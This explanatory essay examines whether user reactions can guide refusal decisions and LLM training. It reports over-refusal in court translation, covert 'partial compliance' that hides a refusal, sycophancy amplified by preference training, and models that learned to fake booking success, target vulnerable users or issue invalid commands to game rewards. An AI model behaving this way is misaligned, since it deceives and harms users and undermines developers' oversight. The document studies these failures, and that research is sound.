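Sometimes even the exact words of a request don't settle whether the model should refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote harmless-looking requests and gave each one a benign and a malicious motive. In one example, a user asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time. The user is either a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or someone who wants jokes that could be reworked to offend particular groups.

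The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States to each play the user in eight short exchanges. The user had a benign motive in half of the exchanges and a malicious one in the other half. The requests covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. Participants read the motive and the request, then a response that GPT-4o had written in advance using one of five strategies.

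| Strategy | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines briefly, without a reason |
| Refusal with an explanation | Declines and says why |
| Redirection | Declines but offers related information |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without the useful specifics, and doesn't say that it is declining |
| Full compliance | Answers the request in full |

In some exchanges, the benign request got a full answer and the malicious one got some form of refusal. In others, the researchers reversed this, so the benign request got a refusal and the malicious one got help. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and ethical appropriateness.

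How the model responded affected these ratings far more than the user's motive, which had almost no effect overall, even on ratings of whether the response was ethically appropriate. People preferred full compliance whatever their motive, and direct refusals scored lowest on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did.

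The strongest predictor was how well the response had matched the participant's expectations. Participants rated the match themselves just after seeing the response, which limits what this result shows. Someone pleased with an answer might well say they had expected it.

The researchers also found that the response strategy predicted what people considered ethically appropriate, even after they took the motive into account. So a company can't avoid the problem by replacing "Did you like this response?" with "Was it right to refuse?", because the answer to the second question also depends partly on how the model responded.

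The researchers found that motive did affect how people reacted to refusals. Those with malicious motives reacted more negatively to correct refusals than those with benign motives did to over-refusals. If real users behave this way, the angriest complaints could be the ones that least justify changing the rules.

That conclusion depends on participants adopting their assigned roles, which Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm. Someone who is only pretending to want offensive jokes has no real plan that a refusal could frustrate. The requests also sounded innocent, so participants may have found a refusal absurd whatever intent they were assigned.

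The design does illustrate a difficulty real models face. The humorist and the person looking for hurtful material send the same sentence, and unless one of them says more, the model has to treat them alike. The humorist's complaint would be right about their own case, but it couldn't show how many other people send the same request with bad intentions, or how much harm an answer would help them do. The harm from old jokes is small, so the model clearly should answer, but the harm from helping someone trace a person's home address could be serious.

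### Refusals that users don't notice

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it withholds specific details and frustrates users less. The model gives a deliberately vague or incomplete response without saying that it has left anything out. They also describe this as creating "an illusion of compliance", which makes its high ratings harder to trust. Some people may have rated it well because they didn't realise it was a refusal.

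Being open about a refusal matters most when the refusal is a mistake. A nurse who asks about a dangerous drug combination and gets a vague answer may assume there is nothing more to know, whereas an open refusal would let the nurse explain the reason for asking or look elsewhere. The company would receive fewer complaints about the vague answer, but only because the one person who could have reported the over-refusal didn't know about it. A model can avoid this by giving the same general information and saying that it is leaving out the details.

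Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that they rarely used partial compliance. The researchers then had six automated evaluators (five reward models and GPT-4o) score the five strategies. The evaluators often scored partial compliance lowest, but they disagreed about which strategy was best. On a set of requests that looked harmful, two reward models preferred full compliance whatever the user's motive, while the others ranked it lower. So a developer couldn't determine which refusals were correct by using any one of these evaluators' scores in place of users' votes.

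### When the complaint is right

Some over-refusal is easy to recognise because the task leaves little doubt about what the model should do. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested models on translating and summarising material for criminal courts. The models refused 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries on ethical grounds or because of the content. Three AI models independently judged which responses were refusals, and they almost always agreed.

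The refusals were wrong because criminal cases involve violence and abuse, and a court needs an accurate account of them. They would have been wrong even if every clerk had accepted them politely. A clerk's complaint would still be useful, because the developer may not have known that courts were using the model this way or that it was refusing about one document in fifteen.

Models can also be too strict about rules. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models may decline to help people get round a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd. A tenant's complaint about such a refusal may be better justified than the refusal itself.

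Anger at refusals is probably a small part of users' dissatisfaction. In the chat logs that Liu, Zhang and Choi examined, refusals were rare and no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. In Pasch's data, ethical and technical refusals together made up about 6% of responses. A company whose ratings have fallen should therefore check whether the complaints followed refusals before blaming its safety rules.

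But the averages can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may never get a refusal, while a court translator could get several in a week. Some people who are refused will rephrase the request or leave without complaining, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of over-refusal.

### What users can say about the wording

Users can judge how a model refused much better than they can judge whether it should have. If someone says a refusal was insulting or confusing, their reaction is direct evidence that it was. They may have good reason to object even when the model was right to decline.

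Li and colleagues tested 16 recent models on 200 harmful requests. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partly 4%. When they refused, most of them usually said that the request was harmful or wrong rather than citing their own rules or limits. The researchers warn that such wording can make users feel ashamed or provoked, especially on sensitive subjects. They classified the text and didn't measure users' feelings, but their findings show that complaints about moralising have a basis. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, similarly found that chatbots tend to moralise when they refuse, despite opening with an apology.

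Users' reactions also give fairly consistent evidence about how to refuse better. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that people in earlier studies generally preferred refusals that gave an explanation and suggested alternatives. In Pasch's data, longer ethical refusals won more often, as did those that engaged more closely with the prompt. The longer ones may have done better because they contained useful alternatives, so adding apologies to a short refusal might not help.

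A company can test the wording of a refusal by randomly giving people who make the same request one of two versions. Both versions withhold the same help, so a consistent difference in ratings must come from the wording. Comparing ratings of a refusal with ratings of a helpful response can't show whether the model should refuse, because the person who wants to read an ex-partner's email and the interpreter with the victim's statement would both prefer the response that helps.

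A fact in the complaint can bear on that decision. If the interpreter replies that the statement is evidence for a hearing, the company can check whether courts use the model for such work and whether its rules allow for it. If the interpreter only types "useless", the company learns that someone was annoyed but has to find the reason in the request.

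## What happens when a model is trained on these reactions?

If users lean slightly towards a worse kind of answer, training on their reactions can make it the model's usual kind.

### How a small preference grows

In the ideal solution to the reinforcement learning problem, each answer's probability follows the formula

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*y* is a possible answer to a prompt, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π\*(y) is its probability after training. r(y) is the reward model's score for the answer, and β, written as τ earlier, sets how strongly training penalizes drifting away from the starting model. exp(r(y)/β) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power r(y)/β. ∝ means "proportional to", so to get actual probabilities we divide the right-hand side for each answer by its total over all possible answers.

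Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and people prefer a flattering answer to a plain one 62% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, flattering answers then score ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5 points, higher. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 2.7 to 9, so flattering answers rise to about 23%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e^5, or about 148, and flattering answers rise to about 94%. The model then gives plain answers only about 6% of the time, although people prefer them in 38% of comparisons.

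The starting share also matters, as the same half-point lead shows:

| Flattering answers before training | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

An answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, because the formula only makes answers the model could already give more or less likely. Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal solution, so these figures show which way training pushes the model more reliably than how far.

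### When training increases agreement

The score advantage of flattering answers varies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed how this variation affects training. They considered prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divided the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. When the penalty is strong, training increases agreement if the agreeing answers score higher on average.

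When the penalty is weak, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.2, and the rest score 1. The agreeing answers average −0.08, slightly below the corrections. With β at 2, training makes agreement slightly rarer. With β at 0.1, training favors the high-scoring agreeing answers so strongly that a model that began by agreeing 10% of the time ends up agreeing more than 99% of the time. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected agreement to become rarer.

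Averages can mislead in the human choices too. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5% do in the tenth. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the agreeing answer a lead of 0.2 points in each of the nine pairs and a deficit of 2.9 in the tenth. On average, the agreeing answers are about 0.1 points behind, although they won most of the pairs. Strong rejection of the worst flattery can therefore outweigh a mild preference for the rest.

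Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by adding "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

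The researchers tested the effect of optimising for these scores by having a model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. Selection therefore made the chosen answers more truthful on most prompts, because the reward model scored truthful answers higher there. A similar selection test by Sharma, McCain and colleagues barely changed the share of disempowering replies, which is consistent with a reward model that neither strongly favours nor strongly penalises them.

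Even so, a model was more sycophantic overall after full reinforcement learning than before it. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the misconception in a prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. If they are right, a company can reduce this risk by having someone other than the user judge the answers.

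The researchers also derived a correction that subtracts just enough points from agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising. In the flattery example, it would subtract half a point. To use it, developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. The researchers did not test the correction in training.

### How much comes from people's choices

The 62% in the example is invented, but real figures are not far from it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human choices. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, so when the two differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. The figure was also about 59% for an Anthropic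 dataset of crowdworkers' choices, but only about 52% for Community Alignment, which researchers designed to study diverse values and collected from people in five countries.

Much of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. The worrying cases are those where the user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points. The difference may come from the people, their questions or the instructions they received, but it shows that a preference for unwarranted agreement isn't universal.

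Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure towards inappropriate agreement. The same researchers trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

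Preference training may also get too much of the blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The models first learn to predict text, then learn to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and then go through preference training. The three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, mirrors the user's opinions, or validates users in personal matters.

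In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the opinion test, models trained only to predict text already sided with the user 71 to 72% of the time.

The formula explains part of this, since a model that already agrees with users 90% of the time has little room to agree more. But sycophancy fell or stayed the same in the other five comparisons, so preference training can't have added much to it there. One of the largest increases came after a later, final stage of training, which rewards answers a computer can verify and doesn't directly use human approval. OLMo 3 went from mirroring 81.8% of opinions before that stage to 93.5% after it.

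These are small models with particular training data, so they can't show what happens when a company trains on thumbs ratings from its own product. But they do show that a model's sycophancy isn't by itself evidence that users' reactions caused it. To find out whether they did, a developer has to compare versions of the model from before and after it was trained on those reactions.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

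The calculations so far treat users as one group with one set of preferences. Real users differ, and a model often has clues about which kind of person it is talking to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how training affects a model's use of those clues. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round made answers with a thumbs up more likely and answers with a thumbs down less likely. The updated model then held new conversations, which supplied the ratings for the next round.

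The researchers built four settings in which a harmful answer could earn the better rating.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with a booking | Hearing nothing about an error in the booking tool, which they couldn't see | Claim that the booking had succeeded, ignore the error, or talk the user out of the trip |
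| Advice on a first risky step, such as smoking | The conversation after they had taken the step and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, one tactic was to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

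At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate a difficult truth higher. They therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Users in one group had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice.

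Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the susceptible users' backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible, because it could tell the groups apart by other differences. The other 98% of users would have outweighed the 2% if everyone had received the same answers, but they never saw the answers they would have marked down.

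Training on users' ratings, in particular, can teach a model to exploit individual users' weaknesses. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. But a user's messages can reveal loneliness, political views or a wish for approval, and the same user then rates the answer.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. The tests were already weak, and showed no difference between the harmful model and the original one when 2% of users were susceptible.

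The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through.

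The results also held for Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model. But the researchers wrote instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, and they acknowledge that the setting with risky first steps is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence from real people, who approved more wrong answers after a model was trained to win approval.

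Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones over a longer conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that simulated users were more sycophantic than real people from their first reply onwards. With real people, the user's and the model's sycophancy reinforced each other, whereas in simulations the model became less sycophantic as the user became more so. Simulations could therefore exaggerate how readily people approve, but also fail to reproduce how sycophancy escalates in real conversations. Most conversations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues lasted only one or two turns, which is too short to show this escalation.

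### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a case with real users. According to OpenAI, its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model also generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release. Users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the checks before release tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff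 had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update despite the testers' unease because users had liked it.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are much the same reactions that the new training signal rewarded. If users rated flattery highly during training, they would do so again in the test. The only contrary evidence OpenAI describes came from the expert testers, and it was vague.

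The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It was validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging people to act on impulse and reinforcing negative emotions. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

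OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, not just the thumbs ratings, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It also had some evidence that memory can make sycophancy worse, though not that it does so generally.

Users' thumbs ratings can be a useful signal and still increase flattery if the company gives them enough weight, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores flattering answers 0.3 points below plain ones, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 points above. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, flattering answers end up 0.14 points behind. If the same ratings make up 50%, flattering answers end up 0.1 points ahead. With β at 0.1 and 10% of answers flattering before training, the first mixture would reduce flattery to about 3%,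 and the second would raise it to about 23%.

OpenAI has not published the real weights or retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the signal contributed. The case is good evidence that a worse model can get favourable reactions at every stage up to release, but weaker evidence that those reactions caused the problem.

In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI kept thumbs ratings, which it still considers often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

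### Why Meta stopped short of direct training

Meta reached a more specific conclusion about thumbs ratings while developing chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. These chatbots are for entertainment and company, and Meta explicitly aimed to increase their use. Its main measures were how regularly people used the chatbots and how much active users used them.

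The researchers trained separate models to predict five reactions: whether a user would continue within ten minutes, send a heart, press thumbs up, press thumbs down or write a comment. They found four biases that made such models unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning:

- Users often gave no reaction to an early question that clarified their request, then pressed thumbs up on the final answer. The models therefore scored long answers above useful questions.
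- Users tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common. The models learned to favour pleasantries and flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could predict a reaction by recognising the activity, without judging the answer.
- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest answer.

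In each case the users may have behaved sensibly. Someone who waits for the final answer before pressing thumbs up isn't saying that the earlier question was bad, so it is a mistake for a model to treat the missing thumbs up as evidence against the question.

Version 12 is an example of training a model too far toward a predicted preference. Meta's reward model for user traffic scored the new version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the 50 to 65% typical of successful versions. A second reward model, for conversations with staff and contractors, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long A/B test, how regularly people used the model barely changed (+0.05%), and active users used it 2.9% less. The new version also used far more emojis.

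In this case the reward model predicted that users would like the worse model, but they didn't. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards unusual answers, which the reward model had too little data to score reliably. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify the reward model's mistakes as well as the users'. The A/B test revealed this error because users disagreed with the prediction, but it would not have revealed flattery that users enjoyed.

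Afterwards, the researchers treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%. Because of the four biases and the failure of version 12, they also chose not to use predicted user reactions as a direct reward. They based the main reward on comparisons by trained annotators, and used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up only to help rank candidate training answers. For each prompt, models write several answers, and the chatbot is trained to imitate the best-scoring one if its score is high enough.

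Ranking limits how far a biased score can shift the model, because it can only choose among the answers it is given, but it doesn't remove the bias. If 10% of answers are flattering and a ranking always puts flattery first, a flattering answer will rank first in 57% of groups of eight. Meta's ranking combined several scores, so it presumably increased flattery much less, but the paper doesn't measure how much flattery remained.

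The development process also had benefits. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use, and the rate at which the chatbots wrongly refused users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5%. The researchers can't attribute these gains to thumbs ratings, since the training relied mainly on annotators' judgements. At least one unwanted habit also had a cause other than the reward. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because it copied the style of earlier messages.

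When the coding company Cursor trained its Composer model on live use, the model learned to ask too many clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits to users' code, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Meta's signals would have produced too few questions, because the two companies treated a missing reaction differently. At another stage, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, and the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

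### Learning from the next message

A user's next message usually contains more information than a thumbs rating, since it may explain what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a way to train on these messages without a reward model. The method builds on the observation that a model can often improve its answer after reading the user's reply. It compares how likely the model was to write its original answer with how likely it would have been to write it had it seen the reply first.

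For each token, the training signal is

signal = ln [ π(token | conversation, user's next message) / π(token | conversation) ]

Here π is the model's probability for the token, given what follows the vertical bar and the part of the answer already written. The signal is positive if the next message makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. Training on a negative signal makes the token less likely in future. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, so the user repeats the instruction. The added words then get a negative signal.

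The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat in which corrections and complaints are common. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
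| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding requests (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but they came from ordinary conversations that nobody had rated. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on general requests, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding. When a follow-up had nothing to do with the previous answer, such as an arithmetic problem after a request for an email, the signal was close to zero. The method can therefore ignore many messages that aren't feedback.

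Kleine Buening and colleagues also relate the signal to what the user wants. They assume that users are more likely to send messages that bring them a higher reward, in a precise exponential form, and that the model updates its probabilities perfectly in the light of those messages. The average signal for a whole answer then equals

r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y)

where *x* is the conversation, *y* the answer, r(x, y) the user's own reward, and Z(x, y) a term that makes the probabilities add up to one. On this basis the researchers describe the method as implicitly maximising the user's reward.

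The link is weaker than it seems because Z also depends on the answer. Suppose that, whatever the user writes next, one answer gives them a reward of 10 and another gives them 0. In both cases ln Z equals the reward, so both answers get a signal of zero, although the user much prefers the first. The follow-up reveals a preference only if that preference affects what the user writes. Even if the link were perfect, training would favor what the user wants, which may not be true or good for other people.

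### When the user's correction is wrong

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and answers with it, and the user replies that the capital is Sydney. With that reply in view, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of only 0.2. The signal is

ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39

Training then makes "Canberra" less likely the next time someone asks, even if that person hasn't suggested Sydney. If the model had wrongly answered "Sydney" and the user had rightly objected, the same drop in probability would have produced the same −1.39. The signal measures how much the user's message changed the model's answer, not whether the change was an improvement.

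A model that stands by a correct answer is much safer. If the probability of "Canberra" had fallen only to 0.78, the signal would have been about −0.03. The method therefore does the most damage to models that already give in too easily, which is a realistic concern for small models. When Yang and colleagues tested answers under pressure, OLMo 3 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one at a rate of 63.8% after preference training. Their simulated users pressed harder than most people would, moving from simple disagreement to citations, but the result is still relevant because Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models from the same OLMo 3 family. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method also instructs the model to use the later message "to guide your answer", which encourages it to defer.

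Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test wrong corrections. In their experiments on adapting to individuals, simulated users commented only on style, such as length, tone and emojis, and the judge had instructions to ignore factual accuracy. One model adapted quickly, beating its original version in 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, but they didn't check whether it would adopt a false belief as quickly. The real conversations probably contained some wrong corrections. The stable knowledge scores suggest that these did no widespread damage, but they can't show what happened to the particular facts that users had disputed. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to make a model misbehave.

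Evidence from a related method suggests that many follow-ups are poor training material. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its answers in response to users' feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. Without checks on the rewrites, the model improved by only 2.5 points on a test built around individual users and 3.3 points on standard tests. When they filtered the data for quality and discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points.

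The filter shows that some feedback made answers worse by the reward model's standard, but a reward model that favors agreement could let a wrong correction through. Jin and colleagues did not test that case either. They also ran an experiment in mathematics, where right and wrong are easy to tell apart, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the simulated users in that experiment objected only to solutions that contained errors.

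## Can reactions alone reveal which of them are mistakes?

A developer who wants to keep mistaken reactions out of training has to find them first, which may not be possible from the reactions alone. What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they judge and choose, so different combinations of the two can produce the same thumbs up.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the side effects of six drugs. Three answers are confident and wrong, and three are cautious and right. The user gives the confident answers a thumbs up and the cautious ones a thumbs down. At least two explanations fit all six ratings.

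| What the user wants | How the user judges | What would have served the user's own goals |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Takes confidence as a sign of truth | Right answers to all six questions |
| Confident answers, true or not | Recognises confidence reliably | Confident answers to all six questions |

Judged by the user's own goals, the three thumbs up were mistakes under the first explanation but not under the second. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is correct. Under either one, the user would give a thumbs up to a confident answer that is right and a thumbs down to a cautious one that is wrong, because this user can't tell true from false except by tone.

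The developer could instead show the user a reliable source and ask for new ratings. If the user then rates the wrong answers lower, the first explanation looks better. But a third explanation would also fit every rating, which is that the user wants confident answers except just after reading a source, when they want true ones. That sounds contrived, but it implies that the user never made a mistake.

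### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

An obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether this works. They divided a person into a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and biases. In symbols,

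p(R) = π

where R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation. An observer tries to work back from π to R. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows π perfectly, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of data. For the user with the six answers, the developer would know which button they would press for any answer, whatever they had just read.

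Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The one-line proof is that, for any goal, some possible planner ignores the goal and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Acting on a wrong guess about the goal can lead to a large loss. Whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some goal that fits the behaviour.

The researchers then added a preference for simplicity, which they measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Three absurd explanations turn out to be close to the shortest possible. For the six ratings, they would be:

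- The user wants nothing and simply presses these buttons.
- The user wants to press exactly these buttons, and always succeeds.
- The user wants to avoid pressing exactly these buttons, and always fails.

The three absurd explanations are short because every explanation, however sensible, has to reproduce the user's behaviour. A program for the simplest explanation can therefore generate all the button presses, and a few more lines turn those presses into any of the three, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest explanation.

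Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that reversing both the goal and the planner barely changes an explanation's length. Someone who wants truth and usually chooses well behaves exactly like someone who wants falsehood and usually chooses badly. The Bradley-Terry formula shows this if we add a number *k* for how reliably people choose what they want:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*b* − *a*)))

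The usual version of the formula sets *k* at 1, so if 62% of people choose A, it scores about 0.5 points higher than the alternative. If *k* is −1, A scores about 0.5 points lower, and the formula still predicts that 62% will choose it. More votes can't show which value of *k* is right. Developers who use the usual version have already assumed that people tend to choose what they want and that their errors are random.

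Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that sensible explanations are much longer than absurd ones, because they must specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so behaviour alone doesn't determine these details. But even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation would be only one of several short ones. The proofs also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation has the shortest code.

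To get further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer can't derive these assumptions from the observations alone. People routinely make them when they judge one another, and they often reach the same verdicts, so they must share many of the same assumptions.

Evidence about how someone reached a choice can help too. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confident manner, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who knew whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell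 them apart. Even then, the observer would have to know which of her thoughts were about the cards.

### Modelling particular mistakes

One way to add assumptions is to list the mistakes people might make, then calculate which combination of goals and mistakes best explains their behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

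They modelled temptation by making a reward count for less the longer it is delayed. In the simplest version, a reward that is *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. A person then takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because these count for about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

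In one example, someone eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. Counting the choices suggests that they prefer doughnuts, but on the way to the café they took a long route that avoided a doughnut shop, which makes sense for someone who prefers the café and expects to give in to temptation. The researchers' model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven points. That is weak support for the model's answer, but it shows that many people don't simply count choices.

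Evans and colleagues also found that a few choices often fit several explanations. When people knew nothing about a walker's habits or knowledge, they attributed a single walk to different causes, such as a false belief about which places were open, a preference for one shop over another, or temptation. The three types of explanation that people found most plausible were also the most plausible under the model.

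For the user who upvotes wrong answers about drugs, a false belief is the natural candidate. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the user wants true answers or wants confident ones. The six ratings leave the odds even, since both explanations predict them. The developer then shows the user a reliable source, and the user changes a thumbs up to a thumbs down. If 80% of people who want true answers would do this, and only 20% of people who want confident ones, the probability that the user wants true answers becomes

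(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

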